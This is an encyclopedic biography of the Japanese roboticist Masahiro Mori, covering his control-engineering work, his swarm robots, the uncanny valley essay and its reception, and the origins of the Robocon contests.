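# Masahiro Mori: roboticist, teacher and Buddhist writer

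## Education, university posts, offices and honours

Masahiro Mori (12 February 1927 – 12 January 2025) was a Japanese control engineer and roboticist who held a chair at the Tokyo Institute of Technology (Tokyo Tech) from 1969 to 1987. Outside Japan he is known mainly for a short 1970 essay on the "uncanny valley", his proposal that our affinity for a humanlike object rises as it becomes more like us, then drops sharply just short of full likeness. He also founded Robocon, a family of student robot contests that Japan's national broadcaster, NHK, has shown every year since 1988. Mori had readers as a Buddhist author too. Kimura (2015), in *Hybridity of robotics and Buddhism*, described him as a well-known robotics scholar who both studied and practised Buddhism, and according to *The Metaphysical Can Opener* he became a much sought-after lecturer on the religion, though he was never a priest.

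### Nagoya, Tokyo and the 1959 thesis

Mori took his first degree, in electrical engineering, at Nagoya University. Short biographies often credit only the University of Tokyo, his second university. Robertson (2020) recounts in *No Place for Robots* that Mori joined the University of Tokyo's Institute of Industrial Science, an engineering research institute, and defended his doctoral thesis there in 1959. The thesis was on sampled-data control, a branch of control engineering, which Robertson translates literally as "sample value control".

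Control engineering is the study of making a machine or process behave as wanted by measuring it and correcting it. Its main method is feedback, in which a sensor measures the machine's actual state and a controller subtracts that from the desired state. The difference, called the error, sets the size and direction of the correction. A household thermostat works this way, and it works equally well with an open window or on a cold night because the correction depends on the size of the error, not its cause. But feedback can also cause failures. A correction that is too strong or too late overshoots the target, and the next one overshoots in the other direction. These swings can shake a machine to pieces even when none of its parts is faulty.

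In the simplest version of the theory, measurement and correction are continuous. Sampled-data control covers systems in which they happen at discrete moments. For example, a rotating radar detects an aircraft once per turn, and a digital computer reads its instruments at the ticks of a clock. Between readings, the controller receives no new measurements and holds the last correction.

A small example shows what difference the gaps make. (It is an illustration and does not come from Mori's thesis.) Suppose the water in a tank stands 8 centimetres below a mark, and each correction removes a fraction K of the error. If *e*ₙ is the error at the *n*th measurement, then

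*e*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − K) *e*ₙ, and therefore *e*ₙ = (1 − K)ⁿ *e*₀.

With K = 0.5, the error halves at every step, going from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1. With K = 2.5, the error is multiplied by −1.5 at every step. The minus sign means the water overshoots the mark, and because 1.5 is greater than 1, each swing is 50% larger than the last. The error shrinks toward zero only when the multiplier, 1 − K, is between −1 and 1, which means K must be between 0 and 2.

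K depends as much on how often the operator checks the tank as on how hard they turn the valve. Suppose the rule is that water flows in at half the measured shortfall per minute, or drains at the same rate if the level is too high, and the flow stays fixed until the next measurement. With a shortfall of 8 centimetres, the level rises 4 centimetres a minute. The error is halved if the operator checks again after one minute, but after five minutes the level has risen 20 centimetres and is 12 above the mark. In general, K is the strength of the rule (here 0.5 per minute) multiplied by the time between measurements.

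| Minutes between measurements | K | Multiplier (1 − K) | Error in cm at successive measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | Smooth approach |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 8, 0, 0, 0 | Corrected in one step |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 | Swings that shrink |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 8, −8, 8, −8 | Swings that never end |
| 5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 | Swings that grow |

The same valve rule is safe with continuous measurement. The error then obeys d*e*/d*t* = −0.5*e* and shrinks smoothly towards zero, as it would with any positive number in place of 0.5. The danger in the last row comes entirely from the wait between measurements, so the designer of a sampled system has to choose the correction strength and the measurement interval together.

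By his own account, Mori's thesis was the last research he carried out in the normal academic manner. In *An Uncanny Mind*, an interview with Kageki (2012), he said that most academics pick a topic and then dig out everything in it. He worked like that until he finished the thesis, but found that this approach did not suit him, and from then on he "roamed around". He compared himself to the dog in the folk tale "Hanasaka Jiisan", which barks to show its owners where to dig for gold. He thought he had a nose for interesting things but not the skill to dig them up, and he moved on once other people started digging. He said he therefore had no area of specialty.

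He was probably too modest there. The subjects he moved on to include artificial fingers, artificial touch and walking machines, all of which a control engineer would recognise as problems of measuring and correcting. A hand closing on an egg, for example, has to sense its grip and adjust it in time. His laboratory at Tokyo Tech developed a control theory along with its two-legged walker with flexible knees.

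### The chair at Tokyo Tech

According to Robertson, Mori collaborated before 1970 on research comparing automated with manual labour, and on artificial fingers and organs, time management, and informatics. He was also collecting ideas for machines he could not afford to build. He showed Kageki sketchbooks from the 1960s, filled with designs that he and his students had drawn and pictures cut out of magazines (photocopiers had not yet reached Japan). He had sorted them by body part.

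In 1969 Mori became professor in the Department of Control Engineering, part of Tokyo Tech's Faculty of Engineering. The Institute of Science Tokyo's *Obituary* (2025) gives the date. According to Tokyo Tech, it merged with Tokyo Medical and Dental University to form the institute on 1 October 2024, a little over three months before Mori died.

"Control engineering" was a respectable name for a university department at a time when "robotics" was not. Mori told Kageki that people then thought robots a frivolous subject for a university, a "toy", and that he felt everyone was against him. In 1970, he said, anyone would have been too embarrassed to ask the Ministry of Education for a grant to start a robot project, and even his students worried about what such work would do to their careers.

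Mori was recalling this four decades later, and more people were doing related work than his memories suggest. *The aim and editorial policy* of the History of Robotics Research and Development of Japan, an online archive of the country's notable robotics work, lists a 1964 study of finger function by T. Yamashita and a 1970 computer-controlled manipulator by Hirochika Inoue. Mori's friend Ichiro Kato, at Waseda University in Tokyo, was a pioneer of humanoid research, and the archive also lists a 1974 study of a humanlike manipulator that he co-wrote. Kato believed that engineers could create a mind. Mori disagreed, arguing that nobody knows what a mind essentially is.

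Mori held the chair for eighteen years, and most of what made him famous dates from those years. In 1970, the year after his appointment, he published the uncanny valley essay and founded the Jizai Institute, a think tank for creative thinking. His laboratory began working on two-legged walking in 1971, and he exhibited a group of seven small self-steering robots at the Okinawa exposition of 1975. The class competition that grew into Robocon took place at Tokyo Tech in 1982. He also trained people who built better-known machines than his own. Tokyo Tech's *Professor Emeritus Masahiro Mori, founder of Robocon, talks to CNN* (2017) names one of them, Toru Takenaka, who developed the laboratory's work on walking further at Honda, where it led to the humanoid robot ASIMO.

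He retired in 1987, the year he turned 60, and kept the title of professor emeritus.

### The Robotics Society of Japan

By then robotics, a subject that had embarrassed grant applicants in 1970, had its own learned society. According to the Robotics Society of Japan's *History*, the society was founded on 28 January 1983 so that researchers could exchange information and present papers on robotics. Hosoda (2011), in *The Robotics Society of Japan (RSJ)*, describes similar aims and also includes promoting progress in the field.

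Robots draw on mechanics, electronics, sensing and control, and the people who built them used to meet at separate events. The Robotics Society of Japan's *Activities of the Society* describes how four symposia, on moving robots, robot automation, robot sensors and robots in general, merged into one. The society organises the merged symposium with the Japan Society of Mechanical Engineers and the Society of Instrument and Control Engineers, with the stated aim of removing barriers between academic societies. It has published a journal in Japanese since its first year. A second journal, *Advanced Robotics*, began as English translations of special features from the first and later became independent. The society also sets up study groups, which run for up to two years on topics that members propose, and gives prizes for papers, technical innovation and work by young researchers. Its 2019 annual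 conference had 651 lectures and 1,310 participants.

Mori chaired the society from 1987, the year he gave up his university post. He was one of its first heads, very likely the third. In *Inaugural address of the President of RSJ (2019-2020)*, Asada counts himself as the nineteenth president, with a two-year term beginning in 2019. If every president before him also served two years, the first term began in 1983, when the society was founded, and the third began in 1987.

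The choice was reasonable for a man who disclaimed any specialty, since the society existed to bring together people from separate disciplines and Mori had spent most of his career moving between them.

Mori kept writing for the society's members long after he retired from Tokyo Tech. *Robots and Society of the Future* (Mori, Manabe and colleagues, 1992), published in the Japanese journal, discussed the place of robots in society. Its five authors included Shigeo Hirose, whose jointed, cord-like robot of 1981 is also in the archive. In 2018 the same journal published Mori's commentary addressed to the society, *Demands for The Robotics Society of Japan: Thinking Deeply about Near Future*.

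The archive gives a rough idea of how Japanese roboticists came to rate Mori's work. Its committee, led by Atsuo Takanishi, selects from work that has won the society's awards and other work it considers valuable to the field. Three entries carry Mori's name: a 1971 study of pattern recognition by artificial touch, written with Gen-ichiro Kinoshita and Kunikatsu Takase; the group of seven robots from 1975; and the uncanny valley essay. The essay, which reports no experiment and describes no machine of Mori's own, is unusual in a list made up almost entirely of manipulators, sensors, walking theories and welding robots.

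### Later life, and some dates that disagree

Mori was still living in Tokyo when Kageki visited him in November 2011. He said he had lost interest in robot hardware because he saw nothing in it that he had not already imagined, and that he was working hard on the relation between technology and the Buddha's teachings. By June 2017 he lived in Miyazaki City, on the southern island of Kyushu, where a CNN crew interviewed him for a series on the future of Japan. He explained the history of robotics to them using a computer, videos and a whiteboard.

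Mori died on 12 January 2025. The Institute of Science Tokyo announced his death on 21 February and gave his age as 98, but he was 97, a month short of his next birthday. The year of his birth is not in doubt. *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley* (MacDorman, 2025) gives his dates as 1927–2025, and Tokyo Tech reported that he was 90 in June 2017, which fits a birthday in February 1927. The memorial site Emoria gives his full birth date, 12 February 1927, and his age at death as 97. The university probably subtracted 1927 from 2025 without checking the month. Emoria places his death in Tokyo but names no source, and the university mentioned no place. Mori may have moved back from Miyazaki, or the entry may be wrong.

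Kageki's interview has a similar slip. Mori gives his age as 85, although he was 84 when the interview took place in November 2011. He had turned 85 by the time it came out in June 2012, so an editor may have updated the figure.

It is unclear when Mori began working on robots. Tokyo Tech's English version of his remarks to CNN puts the start "about 30 years ago", which would mean around 1987, the year he retired. That cannot be right, because he was filling sketchbooks with robot designs in the 1960s. The most likely cause is a mistake in speech or translation. The obituary credits him with nearly 40 years of robotics research. Counting back from his retirement would put the start in the late 1940s, when he was barely past 20 and a decade away from his doctorate. The figure makes more sense counted forward from about the time of his thesis, which would include some ten years of work after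 he left the university.

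## Robots he built and the uncanny valley essay

### Fingers and legs

Mori told Paré and Grimaud (2012) in Tokyo in the autumn of 2009 that his first creation was a mechanism with three fingers, and he showed them a photograph of it from 1963. That is the earliest firm date for his robot research, although in the same conversation he also said it began around 1964 and around 1970. In 1968 he and M. Murakami described artificial fingers and a six-legged walking mechanism in a Japanese journal for orthopaedic surgeons, which suggests that he was also thinking of uses for patients.

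Most of his designs from those years stayed in his sketchbooks because he lacked the money to build them. The people around him dismissed robots as toys and, as he recalled to Paré and Grimaud, told him to change his subject when he talked about bringing biology and machines closer together.

Mori's laboratory took up two-legged walking in 1971 and gave its walker flexible knees, which are harder to control than stiff legs. Stiff legs hold a machine up on their own, so it can rock from foot to foot like a wind-up toy. A knee that bends lets the foot clear the ground and softens the landing, but it can also fold under the machine's weight. According to the Institute of Science Tokyo, Mori believed that walking machines needed a creative viewpoint and a philosophy of locomotion as well as technical invention.

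Others in Japan built walking robots before Mori did. *Pouch-Type Artificial Muscle (1970)*, a page of robot history, describes a series of them at Waseda University. WAP-1 (1969) moved on rubber artificial muscles and replayed motions its builders had taught it. WAP-2 (1970) used pressure sensors under its soles to control its posture, and Waseda had reached WAP-3 by the year Mori's laboratory started.

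### Seven robots at Okinawa

Mori's most original machines were the seven small robots he exhibited at the 1975 Okinawa exposition. They moved as a group without external guidance.

A group can do this if each member reacts only to its neighbours. If every robot follows any robot it sees ahead, two that meet become a pair, and a third coming up behind them turns the pair into a line, although none of them has any information about the whole line. A second rule has to make robots move apart when they get too close, or they will pile up. The group's movement comes from the balance between the two rules.

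In *Triops Congregans Masahiro (Three-eyed Beatles)*, his entry in the Robotics Society of Japan's archive, Mori explains how his robots did it. (The first half of the title is a mock-Latin species name, and the "Beatles" are presumably beetles.) Each robot had a left, a centre and a right eye, and followed these rules:

| What the robot detected | What it did |
|---|---|
| Another robot ahead, within 2 metres | Steered to keep it in the middle of the centre eye's view, and followed |
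| The robot ahead only 0.5 metres away | Stopped for a short, fixed time |
| After the pause, the robot ahead had moved off | Followed again |
| After the pause, the robot ahead was still close | Turned away |
| Another robot to the left or right | Turned to avoid it |
| A fence, through two magnetic sensors at the front | Turned back into the enclosure |

The robot steered by its centre eye, whose view had a left part of 20 degrees, a middle part of 12 and a right part of 20. The part in which the other robot appeared determined the direction of the correction. This is feedback, the basic method of Mori's training, with only three possible readings. The middle part spanned only about 42 centimetres at a distance of 2 metres, and about 10 centimetres at half a metre.

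Each side eye covered 66 degrees. If the five fields lay side by side, a robot could see a little more than the half-circle in front of it and nothing behind. This would have helped lines form, because a robot did not react to another one following it, and the follower made all the adjustments. The rules also imply that no robot led permanently. Whichever one had nothing in view set the course until it met a fence or another robot, and then the line could break up and form again in a different order. Mori thought the robots looked like children playing in a school yard.

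All seven had the same mechanical structure and circuits. They contained logic chips but no computers, and the chips' wiring fixed the output for each combination of inputs. Changing a rule in the table would therefore have meant changing the circuit.

Mori told Kageki that he thought these were the first swarm robots in the world. His archive entry describes them as the first "autonomous distributed system", but presents this as his supposition. The broad claim is doubtful because around 1950 the British neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built small light-seeking "tortoises" that reacted to the lamps on each other's bodies, also without a central controller. But Walter's machines were mainly models of individual behaviour, whereas Mori designed seven identical robots to form a group. He did so twelve years before Craig Reynolds published his well-known computer simulation of flocking birds.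 The narrower claim that these were the first robots designed to flock is plausible, but only Mori's own word supports it.

### The essay in *Energy*

In 1970 an editor at *Energy*, a magazine published by Standard Oil's Japanese subsidiary, invited Mori to a round table with the science fiction writer Sakyo Komatsu and the philosopher Natsuhiko Yoshida for an issue called "Robotics and Thought". The editor also asked Mori to write a piece, and he wrote three pages. Mori later called *Energy* "an advertorial magazine", according to EEJournal's *How robotics master Masahiro Mori dreamed up the 'Uncanny Valley'*.

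Mori had disliked wax figures since childhood, especially their faces and hands, and the electronic prosthetic hands then in development made him uneasy in the same way. He based the idea of the uncanny valley on these reactions, not on humanlike robots, which did not exist yet.

*The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), the authorised English translation of the essay, opens by describing monotonically increasing functions, in which *y* keeps rising as *x* rises. A car's speed, for example, increases as the driver presses harder on the accelerator. Mori thought that people meet so many relations like this that they forget there are others, and he remarked that many go through life pushing without learning the value of pulling back. A hiker's altitude does not rise steadily on the way to a summit, because there are valleys along the route. He proposed that, as robots become more humanlike, our affinity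 for them rises and dips in the same way.

The horizontal axis of his graph is likeness to a human being, from 0 to 100%. The vertical axis is *shinwakan*, a word he coined, which the authorised translation renders as "affinity". Negative values mean that the object is eerie. A bare industrial robot arm sits near the origin, and a toy robot with a face and limbs is well up the first slope. Affinity then falls, as it does with a prosthetic hand that has veins, fingernails and even fingerprints. The hand looks real at first sight, but someone who shakes it feels a cold, limp, boneless grip and loses all affinity for it.

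Mori drew a second graph with separate curves for still and moving things. In *No Place for Robots*, Robertson lists what he put on the Japanese original:

| Part of the curve | Still things | Moving things |
|---|---|---|
| First slope and peak | Stuffed animal | Industrial robot, humanoid robot |
| Valley | Mask of an emaciated man, corpse (lowest), realistic prosthetic hand | Zombie (lowest), powered prosthetic hand, physically disabled person |
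| Second slope and peak | Ordinary doll, mask of an old man | Bunraku puppet, ill person, healthy person (highest) |

The masks come from noh, a form of Japanese theatre, and the emaciated man represents a ghost from hell. Bunraku puppets are about a metre tall and need three puppeteers each. Mori conceded that they do not look very human close up. But from a seat in the theatre, their size stops mattering, their eyes and hands move convincingly, and the audience becomes absorbed.

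Mori argued that movement makes the peaks higher and the valley deeper. An industrial robot is a greasy machine when switched off, though people feel some affinity for it if its gripper speeds up and slows down like a human hand. But movement makes a realistic prosthetic hand eerier. The best commercial model, made in Vienna, used electrodes on the skin to detect the faint current in the arm muscles when the wearer meant to move the fingers, then amplified the signal to run a small motor. Mori thought that a woman who shook such a hand in the dark would shriek.

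One of his examples does not fit the graph well. A robot at the 1970 exposition in Osaka had 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face for smiling, and its designer found that at half speed the smile turned creepy. Only the timing had changed, since the robot looked the same and was moving in both cases. The graph's two curves cannot show that difference, and a full account would need at least one more axis, for how humanlike the movement is.

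Mori explained the valley briefly. On his graph, a healthy person is at the top of the curve for moving things and a corpse is at the bottom of the curve for still things, so a person who dies drops from one to the other. He therefore thought the eerie feeling was part of our instinct for self-preservation. In a footnote he narrowed this to dangers that can come close to us, such as corpses and members of other species, not windstorms and floods. He admitted that he had not thought deeply about the question.

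### Stopping at the first peak

In the essay, Mori advised designers to aim for the first peak. The second is higher, but a design that falls slightly short of it lands in the valley. He suggested that a deliberately nonhuman design could be both safe and attractive. Spectacles look nothing like eyeballs, yet they can give the wearer a charming new pair of eyes, and he thought prosthetic hands could become fashionable in the same way. His other example was a wooden hand by a carver of Buddhist statues, which had no fingerprints and kept the colour of the wood, but had beautiful curves.

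Four decades later he still advised designers to stop before the valley. He told Kageki that a robot exactly like a person did not interest him, and that he found the design of Honda's ASIMO, which is plainly a robot, more invigorating. He compared trying to cross the valley to carving a Buddha, where the last touch of the knife can ruin the statue. When Kageki asked whether any robot had crossed, he named HRP-4C, an adult-sized Japanese humanoid, but added that it might still be a little eerie. He also doubted that helpful robots had to be humanoid, since one that did housework could not compete on price with a vacuum cleaner and a dishwasher.

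### From no response to a gold rush

Mori told Kageki that the essay drew practically no response when it came out. According to his archive entry on it, also called *The Uncanny Valley*, it received almost no attention before 2005. The university's obituary says the idea drew a large response, but it probably confuses the idea's later fame with its initial reception.

The idea had some influence in Japan before it became famous. MacDorman (2019) writes in *La Vallée de l'Étrange de Mori Masahiro* that for about thirty years roboticists in Japan and elsewhere treated avoiding close human likeness as a basic principle, and that some funding committees were reluctant to pay for androids, robots that closely imitate human appearance. MacDorman saw this firsthand after joining Hiroshi Ishiguro's android laboratory at Osaka University in 2003. Ishiguro eventually persuaded the roboticist Hirochika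 Inoue to support an improved android for the 2005 exposition in Aichi. One condition was that the public must never see it switched off or partly dismantled.

Little of this appeared in print. Robertson searched Google Scholar for Japanese articles on the uncanny valley published from 1970 to 2000 and found four, two of them by Mori. The two accounts are compatible if the idea spread mainly through conversation and committee meetings.

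The English name "uncanny valley" came from Jasia Reichardt, a British curator and critic, in her 1978 book *Robots: Fact, Fiction, and Prediction*. She worked from an English summary that the graphic designer Kohei Sugiura sent her. In May 2001, a *Los Angeles Times* article used the phrase to explain why audiences relate better to outlandish animated figures than to nearly human ones. Critics then applied it to a series of realistic computer-animated films that did badly, which MacDorman thinks may have been unfair.

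The turning point for research on the valley was a workshop at a humanoid robotics conference in Tsukuba, Japan, in December 2005, which MacDorman organised with Christian Keysers and Frank Pollick. Earlier that year, MacDorman and Takashi Minato had made a quick, incomplete translation of the essay for their own use, and it spread widely with its mistakes. Robertson counted about 40 English-language entries on the valley in Google Scholar for the 1990s, 1,400 for the 2000s and more than 11,000 for the 2010s, including duplicates.

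MacDorman and Kageki published an authorised translation of the essay in June 2012, after Mori had reviewed it. The next year he attended a special session on the uncanny valley at a large robotics conference in Tokyo. Robohub (2013) reported that he described how he came to notice the effect, and that Ishiguro also attended.

Mori explained all this by comparing himself, as he often did, to the folk-tale dog that barks "Dig here!" In the version he gave Paré and Grimaud, he barked and nobody came, so he had to dig a little himself. When he found a small piece of treasure, everybody rushed in.

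### The 2005 letter

Mori could not attend the Tsukuba workshop because he had another meeting to chair, so he sent a short letter, dated 18 August 2005, which MacDorman printed in full in 2025. In it Mori made two changes to the curve, and both undermine the original graph more than the letter's modest tone suggests.

First, Mori wrote that a dead person's face can be uncanny, but that in his experience it sometimes gives a more comfortable impression than a living one, because the dead are free of life's troubles. He asked where such a face belonged on the curve but did not answer. Live Science's *'Uncanny Valley' Pioneer Rethinks Creepy Objects* omitted the "sometimes" and reported that he now found dead faces more comforting than living ones. Even with that qualification, the letter weakens the essay's explanation. The corpse was the lowest point on the curve for still objects and the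 main evidence for an instinct of self-preservation. If some corpses are soothing, the instinct is not a response to death itself.

Mori's second change was to place the faces of certain Buddhist statues above healthy people, who had been at the top, and further to the right. His examples were two statues of Maitreya, the future Buddha, and one of the bodhisattva Chandraprabha, in temples in Kyoto and Nara. He saw these faces as an artistic expression of the human ideal.

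The statues cannot rank above living people if the horizontal axis measures physical resemblance, since nothing resembles a human being more closely than another human being. MacDorman concludes that the axis partly measures how fully an object expresses the idea of a person. He finds the same mixture in the 1970 graph, where the old man's mask is close to a real human although it is no more realistic than the ghost's mask. The statues also break the rule that movement raises the peaks, because they stand still yet rank above people who move. When Paré and Grimaud asked about this, Mori answered that the statues seem to hold movement inside their stillness. That may be true of good sculpture, but the graph would then be about art rather than robots.

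### Criticism and evidence

Robertson, an anthropologist, read the essay in Japanese and objected first to its translation. *Bukimi* means something like eerie or ominous, so she prefers "valley of eerie feeling". "Uncanny" is also the usual English word for *unheimlich*, a term analysed by the psychiatrist Ernst Jentsch and then Sigmund Freud, and many writers have wrongly linked Mori to them, though he cites neither. MacDorman agrees that "uncanny" is misleading, but kept it in 2012 because everyone already used it. *Shinwakan* is also hard to translate. The hasty translation used "familiarity", which cannot sensibly fall below zero. Mori suggested "affinity", but that can also mean likeness, which is the quantity on the other axis.

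Robertson also objects to the essay's substance. She notes that the axes have no fixed intervals and that Mori took no measurements. He wrote as if everyone reacts alike, when age, culture, experience and other factors probably make a difference. He also ignored time. In her view, the shock of discovering that a person is an android lasts only a second or two, which is too short to be a reason for not building androids. Mori also put physically disabled people in the valley, though MacDorman left them out of the redrawn graph, perhaps out of respect. Robertson finds the essay callous towards people who wear prostheses, because Mori judges their prosthetic hands by the comfort of "average, healthy" onlookers. She points out that most Japanese makers produce lifelike limbs that help their wearers get through daily life.

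In the 2012 interview Mori said he meant the valley more as advice to robot designers than as a scientific statement. That answers the complaint about the axes, since a sketch warning designers of a risk does not need units. It partly answers the complaint about universal reactions, because designers have reason to be careful even if only some customers will recoil. But the essay also appeals to an instinct, which is a claim about people in general. Mori's statement has no bearing on the translation or on how long the feeling lasts.

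Mori's uncanny valley essay does not help with disability. His advice covered prosthetic hands, so the people who wear them had the most at stake. His wish for stylish hands was generous in its way, and some designers now make striking limbs that do not imitate nature. But his argument was only about the hand, and he gave no reason for placing the person wearing it in the valley.

Researchers have since done much of the measuring that Mori did not. In a 2025 overview, MacDorman cites a 2022 meta-analysis he co-wrote, which identified 354 papers with empirical studies and found a large effect across 247 measured results. Two large rating studies also reproduced the shape of the curve, one with 358 people judging 182 headshots of robots and humans, the other with 539 people judging 251 full-body pictures of robots. Both used still pictures, so they support Mori's curve for still things but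 do not test his claim about movement. However, MacDorman estimated in 2019 that about two-thirds of published studies supported the effect. The evidence on causes in his overview favours perception, in particular a clash between features that look human and features that do not, over an instinct about death. The feeling also arises quickly. In one experiment, people found a humanlike robot about as eerie after seeing it for a twentieth of a second as after seeing it for three seconds.

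## Teaching invention: the Jizai Institute and Robocon

### The Jizai Institute and the marker pen

Mori founded the Jizai Institute, a think tank, in 1970. Its name reflects his aim of freeing people, mainly from habit. *Jizai* means free or unhindered, and *mukta*, in the English name Mukta Research Institute, is Sanskrit for "freed".

The writer and translator Frederik Schodt saw Mori's approach to teaching invention in the spring of 1986, when he interviewed him for a book on Japanese robots. Schodt recalls in *The Metaphysical Can Opener* that Mori lit an ordinary permanent marker with a lighter and announced with delight that it was really a lamp. Mori played similar tricks with other objects in his office.

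This one works because a marker, like an oil lamp, has a store of flammable liquid and a porous wick that draws the liquid to the tip. Anyone who thinks about the parts can see that a marker could serve as a lamp, but most people think only of its purpose, which is writing. Psychologists call this habit functional fixedness.

Toru Takenaka, the former student of Mori's who worked on ASIMO at Honda, later explained the thinking behind such exercises in *Knowing to create a Robot* (Takenaka, 2017), which combines Mori's teaching with some of Takenaka's own lessons. In this view, a thing is good or bad only in how it is used. An inventor should first look at it neutrally, which loosens fixed ideas, and then find a use that turns a bad property into a good one. For example, the marker's flammable liquid, a hazard in a pen, can be used as lamp fuel.

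Takenaka also described the stages of invention. The inventor observes and thinks about the problem to the point of nausea, then forgets it. The solution comes later as a picture, often in the bath, and reason explains it afterwards. He argued that if reason alone can reach an idea, someone else has usually already had it. He relied on experience, which is weak evidence here because people remember when a bath gave them an idea and forget when it didn't.

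He recommended that groups use a variant of the KJ method, Jiro Kawakita's way of sorting ideas. Each person writes 10 to 30 ideas on sticky notes, with drawings if possible. They take turns presenting one note at a time, which keeps a few people from doing all the talking. They sort the notes on a large sheet of paper while discussing them, and then start again. He also advised building prototypes early, because engineers starting from nothing do not yet know what they need to learn. Both the procedure and this advice may owe more to Takenaka than to Mori.

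### Two batteries and a passenger

According to Tokyo Tech's *"Roots of Robocon" monument unveiled* (2019), Mori proposed a competition in 1982 as part of the Control Engineering and Design Course. Students had to design and build a mechanism that would carry a person over a set distance as fast as possible, using only two D-size batteries.

A rough estimate shows where the difficulty lies. (The figures are assumptions for illustration, not measurements from the contest.) Suppose the passenger weighs 60 kilograms, the car weighs 20, the course is 50 metres long, and rolling resistance is 1% of the total weight. The force needed to keep the car moving is then

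*F* = 0.01 × 80 × 9.8 ≈ 7.8 newtons,

and the work over the whole course is 7.8 × 50, or about 390 joules. Two fresh alkaline D cells hold roughly 100,000 joules. Even if half of that went to waste, they would have enough energy for more than a hundred runs.

The hard part is getting the energy out quickly. Every battery has some internal resistance, so a larger current lowers its voltage and heats it up. If the two cells together supply 3 volts and have an internal resistance of 0.4 ohms, the most power they can deliver is

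*P* = 3² / (4 × 0.4) ≈ 5.6 watts.

If the motor and gears waste half of this, about 2.8 watts reach the wheels. A leisurely cyclist produces some twenty times as much. The car's steady speed is this power divided by the force, so every newton of resistance costs time:

| Weight of car | Rolling resistance | Force | Steady speed | Time for 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | 1% of total weight | 7.8 N | 0.36 m/s | 139 s |
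| 10 kg | 1% | 6.9 N | 0.41 m/s | 122 s |
| 20 kg | 0.5% | 3.9 N | 0.72 m/s | 70 s |
| 10 kg | 0.5% | 3.4 N | 0.82 m/s | 61 s |

Accelerating would add at most about eight seconds. Halving the car's weight saves only an eighth of the time, because the passenger makes up most of the load. Halving the resistance halves the time, so a team would do better to improve the wheels and bearings than to lighten the frame.

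The table also assumes perfect gearing. The cells deliver their full 5.6 watts only at 3.75 amps. If the gearing is too high, as when a cyclist starts on a hill in top gear, the motor labours or stalls and the current mostly heats the cells. If it is too low, the motor spins easily but draws too little power. Students had to match the battery, motor, gears and wheels to one another, which they could not do by perfecting each part separately.

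A professor of control engineering, quite possibly Mori himself, described the race in the campus magazine 東京工大クロニクル (1982) ("Tokyo Tech Chronicle"), calling it a "dry-cell eco-run". The fourth team's car stopped after about 2 metres. The spectators held their breath for ten seconds or more before it began to creep forward. Students ran over and surrounded it, cheering it on as it kept almost stopping and starting again. It crossed the line after 7 minutes and 18 seconds. An overloaded car can behave like this because run-down cells recover some of their voltage while they rest.

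The professor had not seen such excitement and laughter among students for years. He wrote that modern education has statements and commands but no exclamations, and that education without emotion is dead. In another course, the department also ran a contest for flying machines that carried a single AA cell, and the machine that stayed in the air longest won. This was a considerably different problem, because a battery's weight matters far more to a small aircraft than to a car carrying a passenger.

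In May 2019 Tokyo Tech unveiled *Roots of Robocon*, a monument in the form of two dry cells, where the finish line had been. Mori, then 92, attended the ceremony and commented live on film of the first race. The monument carries his motto *monozukuri wa hitozukuri*, which means that making things forms the people who make them. Tokyo Tech translates it more loosely as "Those who make, learn", which is narrower because the motto is about the whole person and not just what they know.

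### From the classroom to television

Six years after the class race, the national broadcaster, NHK, took up the idea. In June 1988 Tadaaki Miyasaka, a physics teacher at a technical college in Nagano, received a letter from NHK inviting entries for a "dry-cell car speed race". (Japan's technical colleges train engineers for five years from the age of about 15.) According to Miyasaka's *Practical Examples of Manufacturing Education through the NHK Robot Contest* (1999), each car had to carry a 60-kilogram person 50 metres on two D cells. NHK invited 49 national colleges and chose eight teams from their written proposals.

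Twelve of Miyasaka's students met to discuss the problem, which they thought nearly impossible. They proposed storing energy in two bows and releasing it through a tapered axle, so that the car would gather speed gradually. This was a clever answer to the shortage of power, since a spring can store energy slowly and release it quickly. But on the figures above, storing 390 joules would take well over two minutes, so the design would have helped only if the team could wind the bows before timing began. NHK did not select the design.

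NHK broadcast the race in prime time at New Year. Miyasaka reports a large response, including a call from a company president who wanted to hire one of the students.

Robots were introduced the following year. In 1989 teams had to move a rugby ball across a course and lower it upright into a hole, using wire-controlled machines. The 1994 robots threw flying discs at targets 8 metres away. By 1998 a large machine had to release "seeds" that travelled to their targets without human control and then opened into flowers.

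Other contests grew up alongside this one:

| Contest | First held | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Tech class race | 1982 | Students of control engineering |
| NHK technical college contest | 1988 | Technical colleges in Japan |
| International Design Contest | About 1990 | Tokyo Tech, MIT and other universities |
| NHK Student Robot Contest | 1991 | Universities and colleges in Japan |
| ABU Asia-Pacific Robot Contest | 2002 | National representatives from the region |

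The NHK student contest selects Japan's entry for the ABU (Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union) contest. India Education Diary's *Tokyo Institute Of Technology team receives award* (2023) reports that 22 teams took part in that year's student contest. The student contest was still running in June 2026, when RoboTech, the University of Tokyo's team, came second.

Mori proposed the class race of 1982, which involved no robots. Masashi Shimizu, another emeritus professor at Tokyo Tech, received NHK's Broadcasting Culture Award in 2018 for his work developing the televised version. The first NHK contest used Mori's task almost unchanged, so his contribution to it was also large. The Institute of Science Tokyo combines these two events when it credits Mori with founding Robocon to promote robotics and dates its beginning to 1988.

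Others had turned engineering classes into competitions before Mori. *From pencil and paper to hands-on making* (Mallinson, 2015) includes a photograph of an excited crowd at the 1979 final of MIT's design course. When MIT and the Tokyo Institute of Technology launched the International Design Contest, each already had its own tradition of student competitions.

### What contestants learn

Miyasaka coached teams in 1989, 1994 and 1998, and his account is useful because it includes his failures. The 1989 team built a very light machine out of balsa wood, which they knew from model aircraft. They used the batteries, which normally just add weight, as a counterweight for lifting the ball. Miyasaka used the work to teach mechanics. Students had learned in class that force equals mass times acceleration, but he thought they really understood the equation only when they had to make a robot start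 quickly. Their machine finished in 16 seconds and lost to the eventual champions by two seconds.

In 1994 Miyasaka guided his students closely, and he worried that he was giving too many orders. For the 1998 contest he let a very able team follow its own design. Few members came to the summer sessions, the leader fell ill, and the groups building different parts worked separately. The robot reached the contest without a full test run. It won one match by default and another on the judges' decision before it lost. He concluded that he had relied too much on the students' independence.

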